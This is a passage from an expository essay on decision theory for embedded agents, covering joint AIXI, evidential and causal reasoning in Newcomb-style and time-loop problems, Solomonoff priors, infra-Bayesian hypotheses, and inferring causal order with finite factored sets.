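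An agent that reasons with probabilities avoids this trap as long as it never becomes certain of its own choice. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts both its percepts and its own actions with one mixture of programs. Each action changes the programs' weights, so it counts as evidence about the world, much as it does under the evidential rule that considers the next action.

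One test of this idea uses a very simple world, in which each percept copies the action just before it. Ordinary AIXI always gives a complete run of correct percepts at least some fixed positive probability, because a short program describes this world. For joint AIXI, that probability falls to zero along some sequence of actions. This happens partly because some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities add up to less than one. If the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to one at every step, it eventually predicts any deterministic world correctly, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this also works for worlds that involve chance.

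The failure may never happen in practice. An imagined adversary chooses the harmful actions, in a sequence that no program could generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never choose these. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable worlds.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, identify a deeper problem, which is that no program in joint AIXI's mixture behaves as joint AIXI does, so the agent gives no weight to a correct description of its own behaviour. Their own agents consider complete universes, each of which produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. If the true universe has positive weight at the start, the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth. This condition is hard to meet because the agent's behaviour depends on its starting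 weights, so changing them to include the true universe can change which universe is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable mixtures exist, but their constructions are idealised and are not practical programs.

Some agents choose evidentially, as if each action decided which universe they lived in. Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent knows that its opponent is an exact copy, it cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that the copy will too, whereas a causal agent would defect. If the evidential agent thinks the opponent is a copy with probability c, and otherwise someone who cooperates half the time, it cooperates whenever c is above 3/7.

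Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes such cooperation possible. They also point out that today's large prediction models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The evidential rule is therefore easier to build, but the objection about the kitten still applies.

### If a choice could affect the past

Every world considered so far has had an ordinary causal order. Causal agents take both boxes because they assume that their act can't influence the prediction. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) states the assumption more generally: if an agent had freely chosen otherwise, nothing outside the future of that choice would have been different. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) contrasts this with assuming that the prediction would still have been accurate, so that if the agent had chosen otherwise, the predictor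 would have predicted otherwise.

If later events can influence earlier ones, the second description might be causal. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, point out that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, causal theory also recommends taking one box. The intervention "take one box" then makes the box full with probability p, so the causal and evidential calculations give the same amounts.

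Dissolving Newcomb's problem would take a much stronger kind of retrocausality than any that quantum theory suggests. In the retrocausal theories that Price and Wharton favour, nobody can use a later choice to change the probabilities of an earlier result that someone could have read. Whether the predictor put money in the box is such a result, since she could have looked inside at any time. A columnist in the New Statesman (2025) describes rethinking the problem after conversations with Price, on the ground that quantum mechanics is at least compatible with backward causation and that this would dissolve the paradox, but this limit on retrocausality makes the inference too quick.

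Another of Price's arguments, in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2012), compares causation with chance and doesn't depend on quantum theory. Suppose a crystal ball that has always been right about coin tosses shows that a fair coin will land heads. The chance of heads is still 50%, but anyone who trusts the ball should bet on heads. Price asks why good evidence shouldn't also override beliefs about causes if it can override known chances. A causal theorist can answer that the crystal ball provides its evidence before the bet, while in Newcomb's problem the evidence is the choice itself.

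Crystal balls, which would give an agent foreknowledge, pose a separate problem for causal decision theory. *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. David Lewis, who took the causal side on Newcomb's problem, thought such cases were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. The paper defends a version of causal theory that it claims can deal with them.

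### A message from later

A time loop provides a concrete example of a decision made with foreknowledge. Suppose an agent receives a bit at eight o'clock and must send a bit back at nine. The loop copies the bit, so the bit that arrives must equal the bit the agent later sends. The agent receives $100 if a 1 arrives, and sending a 1 costs it $1. The agent has four possible policies.

| Policy | Consistent histories | Gain |
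|---|---|---|
| Send 0 whatever arrives | 0 arrives | $0 |
| Send 1 whatever arrives | 1 arrives | $99 |
| Send what arrived | 0 arrives, or 1 arrives | $0 or $99 |
| Send the opposite | None | None |

The policy "send 1 whatever arrives" leaves only one consistent history, in which a 1 arrives, so the agent controls the message through its policy. It can't wait for a 0 and then change it by sending a 1, since no consistent history contains both. An agent with the fourth policy would fail to carry it out, as Lewis's Tim fails to kill his grandfather.

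If the agent has to send its bit without reading the one that arrived, both theories recommend sending a 1, because doing so is good news about the message and also causes it. Reading the bit first makes the decision harder. If the agent has read a 1, sending a 0 is impossible, so the evidential calculation divides by zero. To give both choices some probability, suppose the loop makes a mistake 1% of the time, whatever the agent sends.

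An evidential agent that has read a 1 knows that it will get the $100, so it saves the dollar and sends a 0. It also sends a 0 if it has read a 0. It therefore always sends 0 and gains $1 on average, because the loop sometimes makes mistakes. Always sending 1 would have gained it $98 on average.

Causal theory gives two different answers here, depending on the version. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent first updates on everything it has observed and then intervenes on its action. This agent also treats the $100 as certain and sends a 0. In another version, the agent considers what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Suppose the agent has read a 1 but has no idea yet what it will send, so it is 99% sure the loop worked. If it sent a 0, a 0 would probably have arrived, and it would have lost the $100. It therefore sends a 1, and the same reasoning applies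 if it has read a 0. The two versions agree in a causally ordered world, because an action there can't affect anything the agent has already observed.

One kind of causal agent gets rich on the loop while the evidential agent stays poor, the reverse of what happens in Newcomb's problem. But the causal agent's reasoning is fragile. If it knows that it always sends a 1, and it then reads a 0, it must conclude that the loop has malfunctioned. A faulty loop turns a 0 into a 1, so the agent might then want to send a 0.

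On Price's earlier account of deliberation, agents treat as fixed whatever they can know before they choose, so the bit in the loop is open until the agent reads it and fixed afterwards. The agent should therefore send a 1 if it hasn't read the bit and a 0 if it has. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential theory, would presumably agree. But one of his arguments against causal theory, as Meulemans and colleagues report, is that it can lead an agent to choose inconsistently over time, and an evidential agent has the same problem in the loop. Before eight o'clock it would want to be an agent that always sends 1, but after reading the bit it sends a 0, so it would pay up to $97 not to read the message.

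In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher suggests a different answer. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and argues that someone who sees the million should still leave the $1,000 behind, because an action can be a means to something it doesn't cause. By the same reasoning, the agent on the loop should send a 1 even after reading a 1. Most people find it hard to pay for something they already have, but agents who would pay are the ones who usually receive the $100.

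AIXI would not pay, because it gives no weight to worlds that violate the chronological condition. It therefore has to treat the bit it received as independent of the bit it sends, so sending a 1 would seem to waste a dollar. It would send a 0 every time and nearly always receive a 0, which fits its belief that the bit it receives doesn't depend on the one it sends.

An agent could instead compare whole policies before reading anything and follow the best one. This works in both versions of Newcomb's problem and on the loop, where there are only four policies to compare. Over many steps, though, it would take more computation than planning for each situation separately.

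## Could an agent find out that its world is not causal?

An agent can learn that its world has no causal order only if it gave such worlds some probability to begin with. Suppose that a bit arrives every morning, and that the agent tosses a fair coin every evening to decide which bit to send back. If there is a time loop that copies the bit, the two match every day. If there is no loop, they match half the time. By Bayes' rule, after a run of matches

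P(loop | matches) = P(matches | loop) × P(loop) / P(matches)

An agent that starts with odds of one in a billion reaches about even odds after 30 matching days, because 2^30 is about a billion. After 50 days, it considers the loop a million times more likely than chance. But if it starts with P(loop) = 0, the right-hand side is zero every day. Yudkowsky remarks in *Causal Universes* that such an agent could never change its mind, even if a professor from the Harry Potter novels arrived with a working time-travel device. He then asks how to list every world an agent might live in, including worlds with stable time loops and stranger features, and leaves the question open.

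Giving every conceivable world the same probability doesn't work either, because what an agent has seen then doesn't help it predict what comes next. If an agent treats all 2^48 histories of Yudkowsky's small grid as equally likely, it has 65,536 histories left after watching the first two ticks. Any given cell is alive at the third tick in exactly half of them.

The agent therefore has to favour some worlds over others, and no way of doing so covers every describable world. For any exactly described rule that predicts a sequence of bits, there is a world in which each bit is the one to which the rule gives the lower probability. The rule gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n) and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Yet describing this world takes only one sentence more than describing the rule.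 Wei Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, asks how people or an AI should deal with uncertainty if they can't use a universal distribution as their prior.

### What Solomonoff's prior covers

AIXI's weights come from a prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and the probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. A program that lists all the histories of the looped grid, discards the inconsistent ones and prints one of the rest would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, so the prior gives some weight to a time loop that the agent only watches.

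The prior does not depend on running time. A program for a looped grid of 100 by 100 cells that lasts 1,000 ticks would differ from the small grid's program in only a few numbers, so it would have almost the same weight. But it would have to search 2^10,000,000 histories. (There are faster methods for loops that send back only a few bits.) If a designer divided each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, the small grid would lose about as much weight as if its program were 48 bits longer, and the large grid as if its program were ten million bits longer. An agent with limited computing power could therefore give such a world some weight in principle but never be able to consider it.

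A loop that the agent can act on is harder to represent. If the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, a short program can fit the daily matches by printing a random bit as the morning's message and the same bit as the evening's action. These predictions are correct, but the program treats the action as a copy of the message, although in the loop the message is also a copy of the action.

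Solomonoff's prior gives no weight to worlds that need hypercomputation, which is computation that no program can do. The standard example is a device that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai imagines a black box that seems to do it. The AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses Solomonoff's prior, so it announces that such devices have zero probability and that the box must have answered every test question correctly by chance.

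Yudkowsky replied to Dai that Solomonoff's method is meant only to predict as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, and doesn't assume that the universe itself is computable. Suppose a person would come to trust the box, and a program of K bits could imitate how that person makes predictions. The mixture includes that program, so it gives what happens at least about 1/2^K of the total probability that the program gives it. The AI in Dai's story should therefore soon start predicting that the box will be right, even though none of its hypotheses contains a box that really solves the problem.

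*polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* describes a harder case. Aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. People verify a few digits quickly and a few more over the next generations. No program can print all the digits of omega, and the paper argues that Solomonoff's method would give the next digit on the sheet a 50% chance of being right, however many earlier digits had been verified. That seems correct for an agent predicting the digits without the sheet. An agent that has read the sheet can do better, because a short program can copy the digits from it. If the instruction to copy takes 50 bits, it outweighs the programs that treat each new digit as a coin toss after 50 or so verified digits.

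Zero probabilities still matter if the agent has to reason about what the box is, not just predict its next answer. Defining the prior with a stronger kind of computer would still give some worlds zero probability, because a machine that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs could not solve it for machines like itself. Solomonoff's prior is also uncomputable, so a real agent has to use an approximation, which leaves out some computable worlds too.

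Norton (2010) argues in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction* that facts about a particular domain justify inductive inferences there, and that no universal scheme does. On this view, whether a run of matching messages is evidence of a time loop depends on what the agent knows about coins, clocks and messengers. This is plausible for people, who already know a great deal, but a designer still has to decide what an agent will be able to consider before it knows any such facts.

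### Hypotheses without an outside

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses reduce the need for a complete list of worlds because they can leave some questions open. AXRP's *14* (2022), a podcast interview with the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, gives the example of an agent that sees one bit every day and has a hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but none about the odd ones. Its hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it prepares for the worst one in the set. It declines a bet that pays $3 if the next odd bit is 1 and loses $2 if it is 0. An agent that averaged over the set and got a 50% chance of a 1 would accept, and it would lose money if whoever controlled the odd bits knew how it bet. An infra-Bayesian agent could learn the regular part of its world even if no program could produce the rest.

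In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use such hypotheses to describe an agent that is part of its world. An agent like AIXI needs both the laws of physics and rules that translate the state of the universe into what its camera shows, and its commands into movements. Kosoy and Appel argue that these rules give the agent's viewpoint too much importance. "All the pixels are black" is a short statement for an agent with a camera, so a world whose laws change whenever the pixels go black takes only slightly longer to describe than one whose laws stay the same. The agent would therefore have to take seriously the possibility that covering its camera with a towel would change physics.

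In this theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. This belief is used to calculate which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output would require a different physical state. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether some large number is prime. If a lamp lights only when the number is prime, the universe is running a test for this. If the lamp is always on, the agent can learn nothing about such a test from it. The agent locates itself in the same way, by working out on which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code.

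The physical states in a hypothesis can be any finite set, so they could presumably be whole histories that contain time loops. But the agent's memory is still an ordered series of actions and observations, and the agent still needs a prior over its hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel had established the theory's basic mathematical properties but hadn't yet proved that it makes learning faster. They also note that the theory seems to restrict what the agent can value in odd ways.

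### Order from independence

An agent could also try to infer causal order from its data. The usual method, causal discovery, tests which variables are independent of each other, with and without conditioning on other variables, and keeps the acyclic graphs that imply exactly those independences. It assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, so the missing arrows in the graph account for every independence in the data.

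A chain from X through Y to Z produces the same independences as a graph in which Y causes both X and Z. In general, independence tests cannot distinguish two graphs if they link the same pairs of variables and if, in both, the same unlinked pairs of causes share the same effects. The 25 acyclic graphs for three variables fall into 11 groups whose members cannot be distinguished this way. Only three graphs with arrows are alone in their group, and each has two independent causes of one effect. Larger graphs have more of these shared effects, and Rohin Shah notes in his Alignment Newsletter that data alone can reveal some graphs completely.

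This method can't discover a loop, because it searches only acyclic graphs, but it can fail to find a graph that fits. Wharton's four sites, linked in a ring, would make it fail if all four could vary. Sites 1 and 4 are independent once we know sites 2 and 3, and sites 2 and 3 are independent once we know sites 1 and 4. But if we draw arrows along the ring without making a loop, at least one site receives arrows from both its neighbours. Knowing that site would then make its neighbours dependent, just as knowing that the alarm rang makes the burglar and the earthquake dependent. Therefore, no acyclic graph of the four sites fits.

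Selection bias can produce exactly the same numbers, so an agent that found this pattern could be wrong to suspect an all-at-once law. If someone tosses four independent coins, places them in a ring, and halves the chance of keeping the record for every neighbouring pair that disagrees, the surviving records have the same probabilities as Wharton's sites.

### Two bits and a hidden third

Causal discovery also depends on someone's choice of variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, compares a poor choice to a doctor's mistake about what the symptom is. He starts instead with a set of outcomes and their probabilities, and considers every variable definable on them. The outcomes could be pairs of bits, for example.

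| Outcome | Probability | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1% | no |
| 01 | 9% | yes |
| 10 | 81% | yes |
| 11 | 9% | no |

The two bits are correlated, since the first is 0 in half the cases where the second is 1 and in only about 1% of the cases where the second is 0. From this correlation alone, causal discovery can't determine which bit causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

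The first bit is independent of whether the bits differ. It is 0 in 10% of cases, and the bits are the same in 10% of cases, so independence requires 00 to have a probability of 10% × 10% = 1%, which it does. The other three outcomes also fit, with 10% × 90% = 9% for 01, 90% × 90% = 81% for 10 and 90% × 10% = 9% for 11. The second bit isn't independent of whether the bits differ, because they match in half the cases where it is 1 and in about 1% of those where it is 0.

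Causal graphs can't always represent the independences among variables when some of the variables completely determine others. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Factored space models* with a case that resembles a gas and a thermometer. The energies of the particles determine the temperature, which affects an imperfect reading. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the reading from the energies, and someone who knows the energies learns nothing more about it from the temperature. No causal graph has exactly these independences.

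Garrabrant uses a factored set in place of a graph. Its elements are all the combinations of answers to a list of questions, which he calls factors and treats as independent. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history but not all of it. In the Game of Life, for example, the factors can be the cells of the first grid. A cell's history then contains nine cells after one tick and 25 after two. Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) compares histories to past light cones, which also contain the cones of earlier events.

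He proves that two variables have no factor in common exactly when they are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. To apply this to data, one assumes that if two variables are observed to be independent, their histories don't overlap. Let H₁ and H₂ be the histories of the two bits, and D the history of whether they differ. The argument has four steps.

1. The second bit and whether the bits differ together determine the first bit, so every factor in H₁ is in H₂ or D.
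2. The first bit is independent of whether they differ, so H₁ and D have no factor in common, and all of H₁ must be in H₂.
3. The same reasoning with H₁ and D exchanged shows that all of D is in H₂.
4. Whether the bits differ isn't constant, so D contains at least one factor, which is in H₂ but not in H₁.

H₂ therefore contains all of H₁ and something more, so the first bit comes before the second. This holds in every factored set that fits the data, even one with hidden factors.

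### What "before" means here

A program could also produce exactly the table above by choosing the second bit first. It would make the second bit 1 with a probability of 18%. If that bit is 1, the program would choose the first bit by a fair coin toss. If it is 0, the program would make the first bit 1 with a probability of 81/82, or about 98.8%.

Garrabrant's method excludes this program because the independence would be a coincidence. If the 98.8% were 95%, the bits would match in 31% of the cases where the first bit is 0 and in 10% of the others, so whether they match would depend on the first bit. If the second bit instead came from the first bit and a separate decision to flip or keep it, that decision and the first bit would remain independent even if either probability changed. This is the faithfulness assumption again, and it is usually reasonable. But an agent can't rely on it completely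 when testing for causal order, because classical causal models of Bell's correlations violate it.

The method fails for yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely. Consider whether a child is taller than the median and whether the child is older than the median. Each has a probability of 1/2, which is enough to make each independent of whether the two answers differ. The four steps would then put height before age and age before height, so no factored set fits. Garrabrant replied that one should not use his framework with probabilities of exactly 1/2 unless there is a special reason. Another example in the same discussion was whether someone has a car on Monday and on Tuesday. If people without cars buy them more often than owners give them up, the independence fails, and the test doesn't show which day came first.

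Even when the method works, "before" may not have its usual meaning. Suppose Bob looks into ten envelopes and then tells Alice what was in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on three envelopes and Bob's on ten, so hers comes before his, although she got it from him. The commenter who raised this case also noted that Alice's knowledge could come before Bob's once she forgot an envelope that he had never seen. Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of time rather than causation. His order is based on what information a variable contains, not on when anyone had it.

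A two-cell world that Garrabrant suggested shows the difference. At each tick, the first cell stays the same and the second flips if the first is alive. If each cell independently has a 90% chance of starting alive, the table gives the probabilities after one tick. After another tick, the second cell is back in its original state. Its history is then the same as at the start, so the method places its state at tick 2 before its state at tick 1. The rule is the same in both directions of time, and the direction comes only from treating the independent state as the beginning. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf made a similar assumption about the initial state and the law.

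An agent can use factored sets to infer what order its variables are in, but not to show that they have no order, because two histories can't each be a proper part of the other. As with causal discovery, the agent can at most fail to find a model. A program might not always be able to determine whether it has failed, since nobody knows whether it is decidable which orderings follow from a given list of independences. The theory so far covers only finite sets, although Garrabrant hopes that an infinite version could describe continuous time and physics.

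### Telling observations

An agent can't prove that there is a time loop just by watching, because an acyclic model can reproduce any record of undisturbed events. The agent has to act and see what follows. Several kinds of observation would still count as evidence against a causal world, though each also has ordinary explanations.

| Observation | What an agent could mistake for it |
|---|---|
| A message matches a choice that the agent makes later | A good predictor, or a hidden cause of both |
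| Sealed laboratories violate a causal inequality | A secret channel, or a selection of runs |
| No acyclic graph fits the observed variables | Selection bias, or variables missing from the data |
| A device quickly solves problems that need an enormous search | A better method, or a powerful computer elsewhere |
| Attempts to create a contradiction always fail by accident | Someone who interferes, or reports only of the failures |

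Even ordinary planning can look like a causal loop, because an agent acts for the sake of later effects. Garrabrant suggests separating the effects from the agent's forecast of them, which is a less detailed variable. The forecast can then come before the decision, and the decision before the effects.

The message is the clearest case, and an agent could improve the test. It could fix the number of days in advance and keep every result, because keeping only the matching days would leave about 30 matches after 60 days by chance alone. It could also choose its bits with a radioactive source, which is much harder to predict than the agent's own thinking. To make a hidden common cause less likely, it could combine bits from several unrelated sources, since whatever arranged the message would then have to account for all of them.

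The agent could also try to send the opposite of whatever arrives. A predictor that has to send a readable message would then be wrong every time. On a loop that copies perfectly, there is no consistent history in which the agent succeeds, so the machine would jam or the message would fail to arrive. This test is less decisive if the predictor can stay silent, because silence would look like a jam.

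Some experiments can't distinguish between the explanations, however often the agent repeats them. Suppose the agent initially gives a time loop a chance of one in a billion, and a hidden predictor who can foresee its decisions a chance of one in a million. If the agent chooses its bits by thinking, both explanations predict a match every day, so the predictor remains a thousand times more likely than the loop. If it then switches to a radioactive source that the predictor can't foresee, each match doubles the odds of the loop relative to the predictor. After ten matches the two are about equally likely, and after 20 the loop is about a thousand times more likely. A predictor who could foresee radioactive decay would also produce a match every time, so the agent would also have to decide how likely such a predictor was before the experiment.
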